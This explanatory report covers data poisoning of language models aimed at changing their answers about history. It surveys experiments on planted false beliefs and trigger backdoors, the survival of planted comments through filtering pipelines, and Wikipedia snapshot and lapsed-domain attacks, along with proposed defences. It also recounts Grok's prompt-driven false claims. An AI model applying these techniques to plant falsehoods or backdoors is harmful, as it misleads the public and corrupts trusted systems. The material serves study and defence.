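# Changing a chatbot's answers about history through its training data, and detecting the change

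## How training text becomes an answer about history, and what counts as tampering

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok produces its answers with a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. The model picks up most of its facts about the past from its training corpus, the text it learns from, which for large models includes much of the public web. Someone who adds, rewrites or removes text in the corpus might therefore change what the chatbot says about a war or a revolution. Computer scientists call the deliberate planting or altering of training text *data poisoning*. They have studied it mainly as a security problem, usually by planting brand preferences, medical claims or strings of nonsense. Few have planted false history, so most of their results need some adapting before they apply to answers about history.

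### From documents to an answer

Many web pages, scanned books and encyclopedia entries give 1666 as the year of the Great Fire of London. Before training begins, software splits this text into tokens, each a word or piece of a word. For simplicity, this example treats "1666" as a single token. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. For any sequence of tokens, the parameters determine the probability of every token that could come next.

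In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer runs passage after passage through the model. After the words "The Great Fire of London began in", the model gives some probability *p* to the token that comes next in the passage, and the training procedure calculates a penalty, −ln *p*. If *p* is 0.01, the penalty is 4.6; if *p* is 0.9, it is about 0.1. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. No step checks whether the passage is true, so a page that gives the year as 1676 pushes the parameters towards 1676 just as a correct page pushes them towards 1666.

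Suppose, as a simplified case, that pages disagree and the unfinished sentence occurs a hundred times in the corpus, ninety times with 1666 and ten times with 1676. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives 1666 a probability of 0.9 and 1676 a probability of 0.1. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token would then answer 1666 every time, and one that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities would wrongly answer 1676 one time in ten. In real corpora, pages word the same fact in many ways, so nobody can predict a model's answer just by counting pages.

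Models still tend to be more accurate about facts that appear often in their training text. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on English Wikipedia alone, after labelling each passage with the people, places and events it mentions, including those it calls only "the team" or "the city". The models answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer correlated with accuracy more closely than any other measure the researchers tried, including views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This correlation does not establish that frequency causes accuracy, and frequency did not fully predict which facts a model learned or kept. Between one checkpoint and the next, the largest model lost 5.2% of the facts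 that had appeared in more than a thousand passages and gained 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) describe how each encounter with a fact slightly raises the probability a model gives it, and how forgetting during later training steps reduces that gain. Models trained on duplicated text forgot faster. This suggests but does not show that planting one false page a thousand times would have less effect than planting a thousand different pages making the same claim.

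In continued pretraining, a developer runs the same next-token procedure on an already pretrained model using additional text, for instance to add a specialist subject or more recent material. Researchers who want to plant a false account in an existing model often use this method because it costs far less than training a new one from scratch.

Given "When did the Great Fire of London begin?", a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with a second question, as on a school worksheet. For this reason, Gottesman and colleagues had to rewrite their test questions as unfinished sentences. Instruction tuning, which is later training on example conversations, turns the model into a chatbot that answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, groups this step under "post-training", together with methods that reward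 answers people prefer and penalise those they don't.

Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models whose developers also released the training text, which is rare. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining of the family's smaller model at 5.93 trillion tokens and the family's post-training at 45 billion, about 130 times less. A model learns nearly all of its history in pretraining, and post-training mostly shapes how it discusses that history and whether it discusses it at all.

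### Four causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot says the Great Fire of London happened in 1676, or blames it on a Catholic plot. The training corpus may have held too many false pages or too few true ones. The developer may also have introduced the fault in instruction tuning. If the people who rated answers preferred those that treated the plot as an open question, the model learned to do the same, whatever its corpus held. A developer can also train a model to decline questions about religious violence. The user then gets no account of the anti-Catholic panic that followed the fire, although the model could produce one.

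A third cause is the *system prompt*, a set of hidden instructions that companies place before every conversation. It is separate from the model's parameters, and companies can rewrite it in minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player and a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The next day Grok answered a question about the Holocaust with the accepted figure of about six million Jewish dead, but added that it was "sceptical of these figures", as quoted by The Independent. By 21 May its answers on both subjects followed mainstream scholarship again.

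The speed of both the onset and the recovery suggests that instructions were the cause. For the Holocaust answer, though, xAI had not confirmed any connection with the changed prompt when The Decoder reported on it. Grok's output included a claim that an unauthorised change was to blame, but a chatbot's explanation of itself is more generated text and therefore weak evidence. The Decoder also described tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated earlier criticism of Musk. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, and The Decoder suspected further tuning of the model. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a prompt change or further tuning altered an answer.

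Training text and prompts can also act together, with the prompt affecting which parts of the training text a chatbot reproduces. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, commented on a later episode in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that models are first trained on unfiltered online text and that changes to Grok's instructions seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce the toxic part.

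The remaining cause of a changed answer is retrieval. Many chatbots look up web pages while they answer. Software adds the text of those pages to the prompt, and the model uses it along with what it learned in training. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which adds web access and other parts. False claims on a web page can therefore reach a user even if the page was never used in training.

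The best-known recent demonstration was an example of this, though much of the commentary mistook it for something else. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact. He also invented a claim about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, which appeared in Google's AI Overview when his interviewer searched for it during the recording.

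Futurism gave the better explanation of the stunt, that it works on the searches a chatbot makes when its training data holds no answer. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, instead presented it as proof that anyone with a website can poison training data. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* likewise blamed companies that scrape the web and feed it into their models unvetted. The timing rules out pretraining, which takes weeks or months. A company could in principle run a short round of fine-tuning overnight, but it would have had no reason to do so for one reporter's home page. Gizmodo's own test is also evidence against its explanation, because the answers soon changed, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misleading and linked to the blog post.

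The hot-dog test is very weak evidence about training text, but it gives some indication of which topics are vulnerable when a chatbot retrieves false pages. Germain chose a subject that no other page covered, and he expects chatbots to do well on a question such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern under controlled conditions. They gave a model a false statement ("The capital of France is Rome") and asked it to complete the same sentence again. The model was most likely to repeat the falsehood when the true answer and its subject had rarely appeared together in training. Their largest model has only a billion parameters, so commercial chatbots may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a false web page would change answers about a forgotten local massacre much more easily than answers about the Great Fire.

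### Kinds of tampering, and who could do them

Tampering with the corpus itself means adding text (new pages that date the fire to 1676), altering text (existing pages with the year changed) or removing text. Removal leaves no false text to find. If every page about the panic of 1666 disappeared from a corpus, each remaining page could be accurate, but the model's account of the fire would still be wrong because it left out the panic.

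What a person can change depends on their access. An outsider can publish pages that a developer's software may collect, and can edit sites that accept public contributions, but has almost no power to remove other people's text. A data supplier, meaning a company or project that gathers, cleans, translates or licenses text for others, can add, edit or remove any text it handles. The developer can do the same to the entire corpus, and can also change the instruction tuning and the system prompt. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such changes because most developers publish little about their training data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes.

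Planted text can be meant to create either a *backdoor* or a *trigger-free false fact*. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might date the fire correctly unless the question includes some odd phrase. A trigger-free false fact appears in answers to ordinary questions, which makes it more useful for misleading the public about history. It is probably also harder to plant, because a false year has to outweigh every page that gives the true one. The odd phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text contradicts what the model learns about it. Success with a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that planting a false fact would work. A false fact is easier to detect, because a tester can find it by asking the plain question but needs the trigger to see a backdoor.

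### Three measures of dose

Researchers report the amount of planted text, or dose, as a number of documents, a share of all training tokens, or a share of the mentions of one fact. Headlines often confuse these measures. To see how much they can differ, suppose an invented corpus holds one trillion tokens in a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Of those documents, 100,000 mention a famous event and 250 mention an obscure one. Every planted document is added to this corpus and is about the one event under attack.

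| Planted documents | Share of all tokens | Share of mentions, famous event | Share of mentions, obscure event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.000025% | 0.25% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 9% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 99.8% |

So 250 documents are a negligible share of what has been written about the famous event but half of everything written about the obscure one. A dose of 0.001% of tokens is forty times larger than 250 documents, though it sounds smaller. Half of all mentions could mean 250 documents or 100,000, depending on the event.

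The number of documents a percentage represents also depends on the size of the corpus and the stage of training. In Olmo 3's pretraining, 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or 59,000 documents of the length assumed here, while in its post-training it is 450 documents.

Altering and removing pages have to be counted differently from adding them. Someone who rewrites pages has to change only 50,000 documents to control half the mentions of the famous event, because each change replaces a true page with a false one. Removal plants no text, so it can be described only as a share of mentions.

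### Settled and contested history

Nobody disputes that the fire happened in 1666, but the number of dead is uncertain. Contemporaries recorded only a handful of deaths, and historians disagree about how many went unrecorded. Who was to blame was even more contested. In 1681, during a wave of anti-Catholic feeling, the City of London added words to the Monument, the column that commemorates the fire, blaming "Popish frenzy". The words were removed under the Catholic king James II, restored under his Protestant successor and removed for good around 1830. The people in charge at each change could claim to be correcting the record.

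People can have the same dispute over training text. A government that floods the web with its version of a famine may call this an answer to foreign propaganda, and a developer that removes a nationalist account may call it quality control. If the definition of tampering depended on truth, a researcher would have to settle every such dispute before saying whether anyone had tampered. Tampering therefore means any deliberate addition, alteration or removal of training text intended to change a model's answers, regardless of who does it or who is right. Restoring accounts of a suppressed massacre counts as much as denying it happened, and xAI's plan to rewrite its training data would count even if every revision were an improvement.

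Tampering doesn't include distortions that nobody intended. A filter that discards badly scanned pages may remove some of the records of a colonial war, and a corpus with little text in a language will hold little of what its speakers wrote about their past. Such gaps can distort an answer as much as tampering does, and it's impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone which of the two caused it.

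Contested history is also harder to test. An experimenter can mark answers about the year of the fire right or wrong, but there is no agreed number of dead to check answers against. The best available measure is how far the answers differ from those of a model that was not trained on the changed text.

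## Whether planted text survives into a training set

A false web page about the Great Fire can affect a model only if it reaches a training corpus. A developer's software first has to copy the page, extract its text and keep it through several filters that discard most of the web. Data suppliers and developers can alter the corpus directly, but an outsider's page has to get through all of these steps.

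### What each step checks

Planted text must first be collected. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's corpus come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's software visits pages and saves their code. It misses sites that block automated visitors, and it doesn't check whether what it copies is accurate. Other software then extracts the main text from the code and removes menus, navigation links and standard notices. A sentence dating the fire to 1676 will usually survive extraction if it is in the body of an article.

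The next filters are rules of thumb that a computer can apply to billions of documents. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, which Graf and colleagues reproduced, these rules drop pages from blocklisted addresses and pages with unsuitable lengths, odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter then keeps a page only if it contains at least two very common English words and a small classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being in English. None of these rules checks facts, so changing a date from 1666 to 1676 doesn't make a page more likely to be removed.

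Deduplication removes repeated text, which limits how often an identical passage can appear in the corpus, whether it is true or false. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus in the same series, lists separate passes for repeated web addresses, whole documents and paragraphs. The paragraph pass marked 19.1% of the characters in the web text for removal.

The remaining step is usually called the quality filter, though Dolma's developers say in a footnote that the name does not properly describe the result. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which covers another open corpus, calls it model-based filtering because a trained classifier makes the decision. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) explains how developers build a common type of classifier. A large language model scores sample pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5, and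 the developers train a much smaller model to imitate the scores, since running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. The paper names Meta's Llama 3 among the models whose developers used classifiers to filter training data.

Developers also have to decide how high a document must score to be kept. In the experiments for *Organize the Web* (2025), researchers took the highest-scoring documents until they reached a fixed number of tokens. Olmo 3's developers used the topic classifier from that work to set a different cut-off score for each topic. A well-organised account of a fire in 1676 could score high enough to pass any of these cut-offs.

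None of these steps checks claims against a source of facts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of the consequences in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected the output of Poison Fountain, a protest service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. In a sample of 158 text documents, human annotators found an invented fact in 41.8%. One document reported on a game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

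The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's text through reconstructions of the pipelines behind three open corpora. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DataComp-LM's kept 0.1%. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for most of the removals, but it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. The computer code gives a cleaner test, because the annotators could compare the share of defective documents before and after filtering. Filtering barely changed that share, which was 66.5% of the code documents they checked beforehand and 65.2% of those that passed the filters.

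### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Much of the early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and measured the resulting damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, investigated whether an outsider could alter one. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content separately. If a listed domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and control what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images.

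The researchers bought several lapsed domains to see whether anyone still downloaded such old lists, and answered every image request with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have altered. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. A buyer could change the pictures but not the captions, so the result has limited bearing on written history, though it does show that a dataset can change after its publishers finish compiling it.

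Developers generally train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which its operator publishes at regular intervals, and not on the live site. Volunteers undo much vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed false text in 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 languages were more exposed than English.

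The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles. They chose the most favourable timing in hindsight and left out the blocks and rate limits that Wikipedia imposes on editors, and they consider rates this high unlikely in practice. However, they also assumed only one attempt per article, which lowers the estimate. Timing may matter little for contested history, because if the editors of a small Wikipedia accept a distorted account of a massacre, nobody reverts it and every later snapshot contains it.

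In response, the publishers of six image collections, including LAION-400M, added cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if a file has changed. The researchers gave the most widely used download tool an option to check these codes. The checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original codes. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

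For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot long enough to include corrections by trusted editors. They estimated that 50% of bad edits would be caught with a five-minute delay and 90% with a one-day delay. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

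### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. Graf and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use reader comments on other websites to get text into the corpus. They examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl batch and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing to the live web. Instead, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of the pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through text extraction and Olmo 3's filters.

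| Step | Share that passes | Remaining from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rules of thumb | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three rows multiply to 5.5%, and the whole chain is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its detailed figures support the lower number. Deduplication made no difference, perhaps because it compared whole documents and a comment is a small part of a page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text did not noticeably reduce a page's chance of passing.

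Graf and colleagues stress that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after filtering. If the filters kept about 7% of all crawled pages, planted pages would make up nearly 2% of the finished corpus. However, in a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the planted share to roughly 0.4%, still several times Wikipedia's.

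These percentages assume that somebody plants a comment on every suitable page in the crawl, which no real campaign would manage. They also give equal weight to a page with one planted comment and a full encyclopedia article, although the article may contain far more text about the event. The chance that a single comment survives once it is on a page with a comment section is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055), a figure that depends on fewer assumptions. A few surviving comments would therefore matter mainly for obscure events, where they make up a larger share of all mentions.

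Planted text that survives into a training set may not change a model's answers, but when Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted brand preferences, the models shifted towards those preferences.

Advertisements proved unworkable as a way to plant text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, and advertising networks fill the slots only when those scripts run, so the archive mostly holds empty placeholders. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, about three quarters of the advertising units loaded in frames that browsers seal off from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code. The result applies only to advertisements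 that outside networks place automatically, not to sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Of 300 documents with a planted claim that one company or product was better than another, 65.3% kept the claim's meaning. In another test, a backdoor trigger, an odd string of letters, survived in only 6.7% of documents. Rewriting would therefore be a better defence against backdoors than against false facts that need no trigger. A false date or death toll is closer to the company claims than to the trigger, though Graf and colleagues didn't test false dates or death tolls.

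### Real cases, limits and proposed remedies

Zhang and colleagues studied text that people had put online. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites run by the developers of anti-AI tools. FineWeb's released corpus predates those crawls, so the researchers searched two batches from 2025, comprising more than 443 million documents. They found one planted page, which came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. The page includes a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

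Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two batches. The researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters keeps about 3% of such pages, so they would expect about one to survive, and one did. A single page is weak evidence that the reconstruction is accurate, but it shows that planted text can reach a released corpus. Because the page is gibberish, it doesn't show how much coherent false history has got through.

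The comment study has several limits. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections from the code of saved pages, so they could not tell whether a site's server would have blocked an automated post. They also tested only one pipeline, and survival varies greatly between pipelines. Zhang and colleagues found survival rates from 0.1% to 50.8% for the same text. The large AI companies may use different crawlers and filters than the open projects do, so the survival rate for the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini could be much higher or much lower than 0.13%.

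Graf and colleagues propose several changes, none of which they tested. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main article. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of the same page from successive crawls, treating newly added user text as riskier. Website operators could require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate more closely. WordPress, a common program for running websites, appears on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so safer settings in WordPress would address much of the problem.

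These measures would also remove accurate text. Comments below a local newspaper article may include eyewitness recollections, and a comparison of successive crawls would flag genuine corrections as well as planted falsehoods. Treating comments separately would not affect a government or campaign group that publishes false history on its own site. To give such a site less weight, a developer would have to decide which publishers to trust on a disputed subject.

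Carlini and colleagues discuss accepting content only if it appears on many different websites, which would avoid the need to choose trusted publishers. They had pairs of images and captions in mind. Applied to history, the rule would make it harder to plant a false year for the Great Fire, but it would also exclude a true account of a massacre found on only one website.

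## Experiments that train models from scratch on altered text

A false page that passes every filter may still have no noticeable effect on a model's answers. To measure the effect, researchers train one model on a corpus with planted text and another on the same corpus without it, then ask both the same questions. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) value such experiments for their simplicity and rigour. The experimenter controls every document each model is trained on, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the planted text must be the cause.

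The drawback of these experiments is the amount of computation they need. Training a model takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Many researchers use about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb known as "Chinchilla-optimal" training. Under this rule, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text and about a hundred times as much computation. An experimenter also needs a separate model for every dose, plus one trained on unaltered text. For these reasons, the largest model in the poisoning experiments has 13 billion parameters and most have far fewer, while some openly released chatbots have hundreds of billions.

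Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost of training by combining ten unrelated experiments in one run. Tests had indicated that the experiments would hardly affect one another. They then retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which they had altered.

### False comparisons, some of them historical

The experiment closest to training on altered history is in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied Poison Fountain. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, they planted 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. The planted text gave some models a backdoor and others false beliefs that needed no trigger.

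The planted beliefs covered 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. For the facts, the researchers always taught the wrong answer, such as that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar, Europe is larger than Africa, or Richard Feynman made his discoveries before Isaac Newton. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 50 questions about each comparison and, for every question, one answer that agreed with the planted belief and one that contradicted it. They added 40 of the questions to the corpus as short conversations in which an assistant gave the planted answer, and used the other 10 for testing.

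To test the model, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers and counted a success whenever the planted answer was more probable. This is a sensitive way to detect a shift, but it doesn't show what a chatbot would say in its own words.

Before testing, Zhang and colleagues turned the models into chatbots with instruction tuning, then training on answers people prefer. The poisoned chatbots still favoured the planted answers more often than the clean ones, for both products and facts. The paper plots the increases on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the planted text changed the outcome of at most about a quarter of the comparisons, on net.

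For the models before instruction tuning, the paper gives only sample answers, such as one recommending HP printers over Epson. In a more worrying sample, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It answered no, and gave areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. The true figures are about 269,000 and 164,000. The planted answer printed in the paper is a single sentence with no figures, so the model probably made them up. A chatbot with a planted belief about a battle might likewise invent casualty figures to support it.

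A false comparison may be easier to plant than a false date. Thousands of pages give the birth years of Caesar and Napoleon, but very few state that Caesar was born first. Little text therefore directly contradicted the planted conversations, even though both men are famous.

The poisoned models may also have put Napoleon before Caesar and still given 1769 and 100 BC as their birth years. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which training a model on "A robin is a bird" did not make "Robins can fly" any more probable. If the same happens with dates, someone who checks a chatbot only by asking for them would miss the planted falsehood.

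The text for each belief made up much less than 0.1% of the corpus. The number of models the researchers planned to release implies that all hundred comparisons went into the same model at each size. If the comparisons had equal shares, each received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. At roughly 40 tokens per conversation, each of the forty conversations about Caesar and Napoleon would have appeared about 600 times.

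Zhang and colleagues consider a total dose of 0.1% practical for an outsider. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of the corpus behind the original OLMo models. Zhang and colleagues multiply these figures to get a little under 0.3% of the corpus. However, an attacker could reach that total only by altering articles on thousands of unrelated subjects. Only a few articles cover any one massacre or fire, so the calculation is a poor guide to how much false text someone could plant about a single event.

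Two of the three backdoors survived tuning. The first made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At the 0.1% dose it worked on up to 100% of prompts after instruction tuning, and it still survived at 0.001%. The second made the model repeat its prompt, and it worked better in the larger models. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. Even before safety training, the models had not learned to answer such requests coherently, so there was no such behavior for tuning to remove.

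Bordt and Pawelczyk later reproduced the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in their own training run, but they did not repeat the belief test.

### A planted preference that mostly disappeared

Graf and colleagues repeated a version of the belief test, using text like the reader comments they had followed through Olmo 3's filters. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with a planted preference for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring the chosen brand, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the brand names swapped.

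The largest model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.001% is 520,000 tokens. The clean version favored the planted brand in 52.5% of cases before instruction tuning and 51.3% after, close to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to those figures.

| Dose | Planted tokens | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after instruction tuning |
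|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the smallest dose had a clear effect. Raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing, probably because the extra text repeated the same conversations. If each planted conversation was about 50 tokens long, the smallest dose repeated each one about 260 times and the largest about 26,000 times. A campaign with thousands of differently worded pages might have had a stronger effect at the same dose, but Graf and colleagues didn't test one.

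Tuning removed most of the preference. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining increase did not grow with the dose, so it is unclear how much of the 2.6 points was noise. Some effect probably remained, because all fifteen combinations of model size and dose scored above the clean model. Larger models lost more of the planted preference. At the 0.1% dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its increase and the largest kept about 14%.

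One likely reason a backdoor survives tuning better than a brand preference is that the tuning examples never contain the trigger, an odd string of characters. Training on ordinary conversations therefore doesn't directly teach the model to change what it writes after the trigger. Those conversations do include recommendations and comparisons, so they can shift the same probabilities that the planted text shifted. Neither team tested this explanation.

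This explanation also doesn't explain why the false beliefs planted by Zhang and colleagues survived, since they had no trigger either. A larger dose can't be the reason, because Graf and colleagues gave a single pair of brands up to 52 million tokens, about fifty times what each comparison in Zhang and colleagues' study probably received. However, the two teams used different tuning data and different formats for the planted text. Zhang and colleagues wrote their conversations in the chat formats of five existing models, so the planted text may have resembled the conversations in which they later tested the chatbots.

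Other results from Graf and colleagues also suggest that format matters. When they removed the speaker labels, the planted text added 18.2 points in the largest model before tuning, almost as much as the labelled version. After tuning, the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's. False history on the web usually appears in articles, which look even less like a chat. If format explains the drop, the effect of planted articles might fade even more, though neither team tested them.

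Brands also differ from settled facts because a clean model has almost no preference between brands for the altered text to overcome. Asked when the Great Fire of London happened, a clean model would already give 1666 a high probability, and there is no reason to expect instruction tuning to lower it. An obscure massacre is more like the choice between Citroën and Renault, since the model may have learned very little about it from other text.

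### What 250 documents can do

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each one's training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They tested whether a larger corpus protects a model by making the planted documents a smaller share of it.

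The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training corpus for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably damaged text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

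Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the planted examples.

They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive instruction tuning, so the figure of 250 documents comes from models that were not yet chatbots. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor during tuning. Its success depended on the number of planted examples, whether the model saw 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

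This doesn't mean that 250 web pages could change the date of the Great Fire, because they would have to compete with all the pages that give the date as 1666. For comparison, Graf and colleagues' smallest dose was 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 backdoor documents contained. It raised a brand preference by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after, in a model one tenth the size of Souly and colleagues' largest.

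A larger corpus can weaken the effect of other kinds of planted text. *Hubble* (2025) describes eight models built to measure what it calls dilution, in which a model remembers inserted passages less well as the rest of the corpus grows. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions. The two findings are compatible, because producing gibberish after a trigger is much simpler than remembering what a passage says. Dilution probably also applies to a false account of an event, because the model must remember what the account says.

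### Medical falsehoods that ordinary tests missed

The medical study by Alber and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, is closer to planting false history than the backdoor experiments are, because it involved false claims about real subjects. The researchers planted false medical information in a widely used training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. NYU Langone Health, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that the smallest harmful share was 0.001% of the training data. Models trained with that much misinformation carried a significantly greater risk of medical harm. The attack targeted selected medical topics, so the false share of the text on those topics must have been much higher than 0.001%.

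Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that the corrupted models' general performance held up despite their errors. Standard medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam-style questions, therefore did little to reveal the errors. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for clinicians, warns against relying on benchmark scores as the main sign that a model is safe. A benchmark covers a whole field with a limited number of questions, so it may contain none about the altered subject. A general history quiz could miss a false account of a massacre for the same reason.

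Alber and colleagues proposed checking the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer and looks for matching links in the graph. As *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* points out, this verifies answers independently of the model, whose own knowledge may be corrupted. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, the check could catch around nine-tenths of harmful content.

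A similar check would work for some historical claims. Databases already link events to dates, places and participants, so software could flag an answer that puts the Great Fire of London in 1676 instead of 1666. The cause of a famine or the blame for a massacre would be harder to check, because historians' arguments about these don't reduce to single links. Someone would also have to decide whose version goes into the database. The check could also miss omissions, since an answer that leaves out the anti-Catholic panic after the fire could still match the database on every claim it makes.

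### Models trained without part of the record

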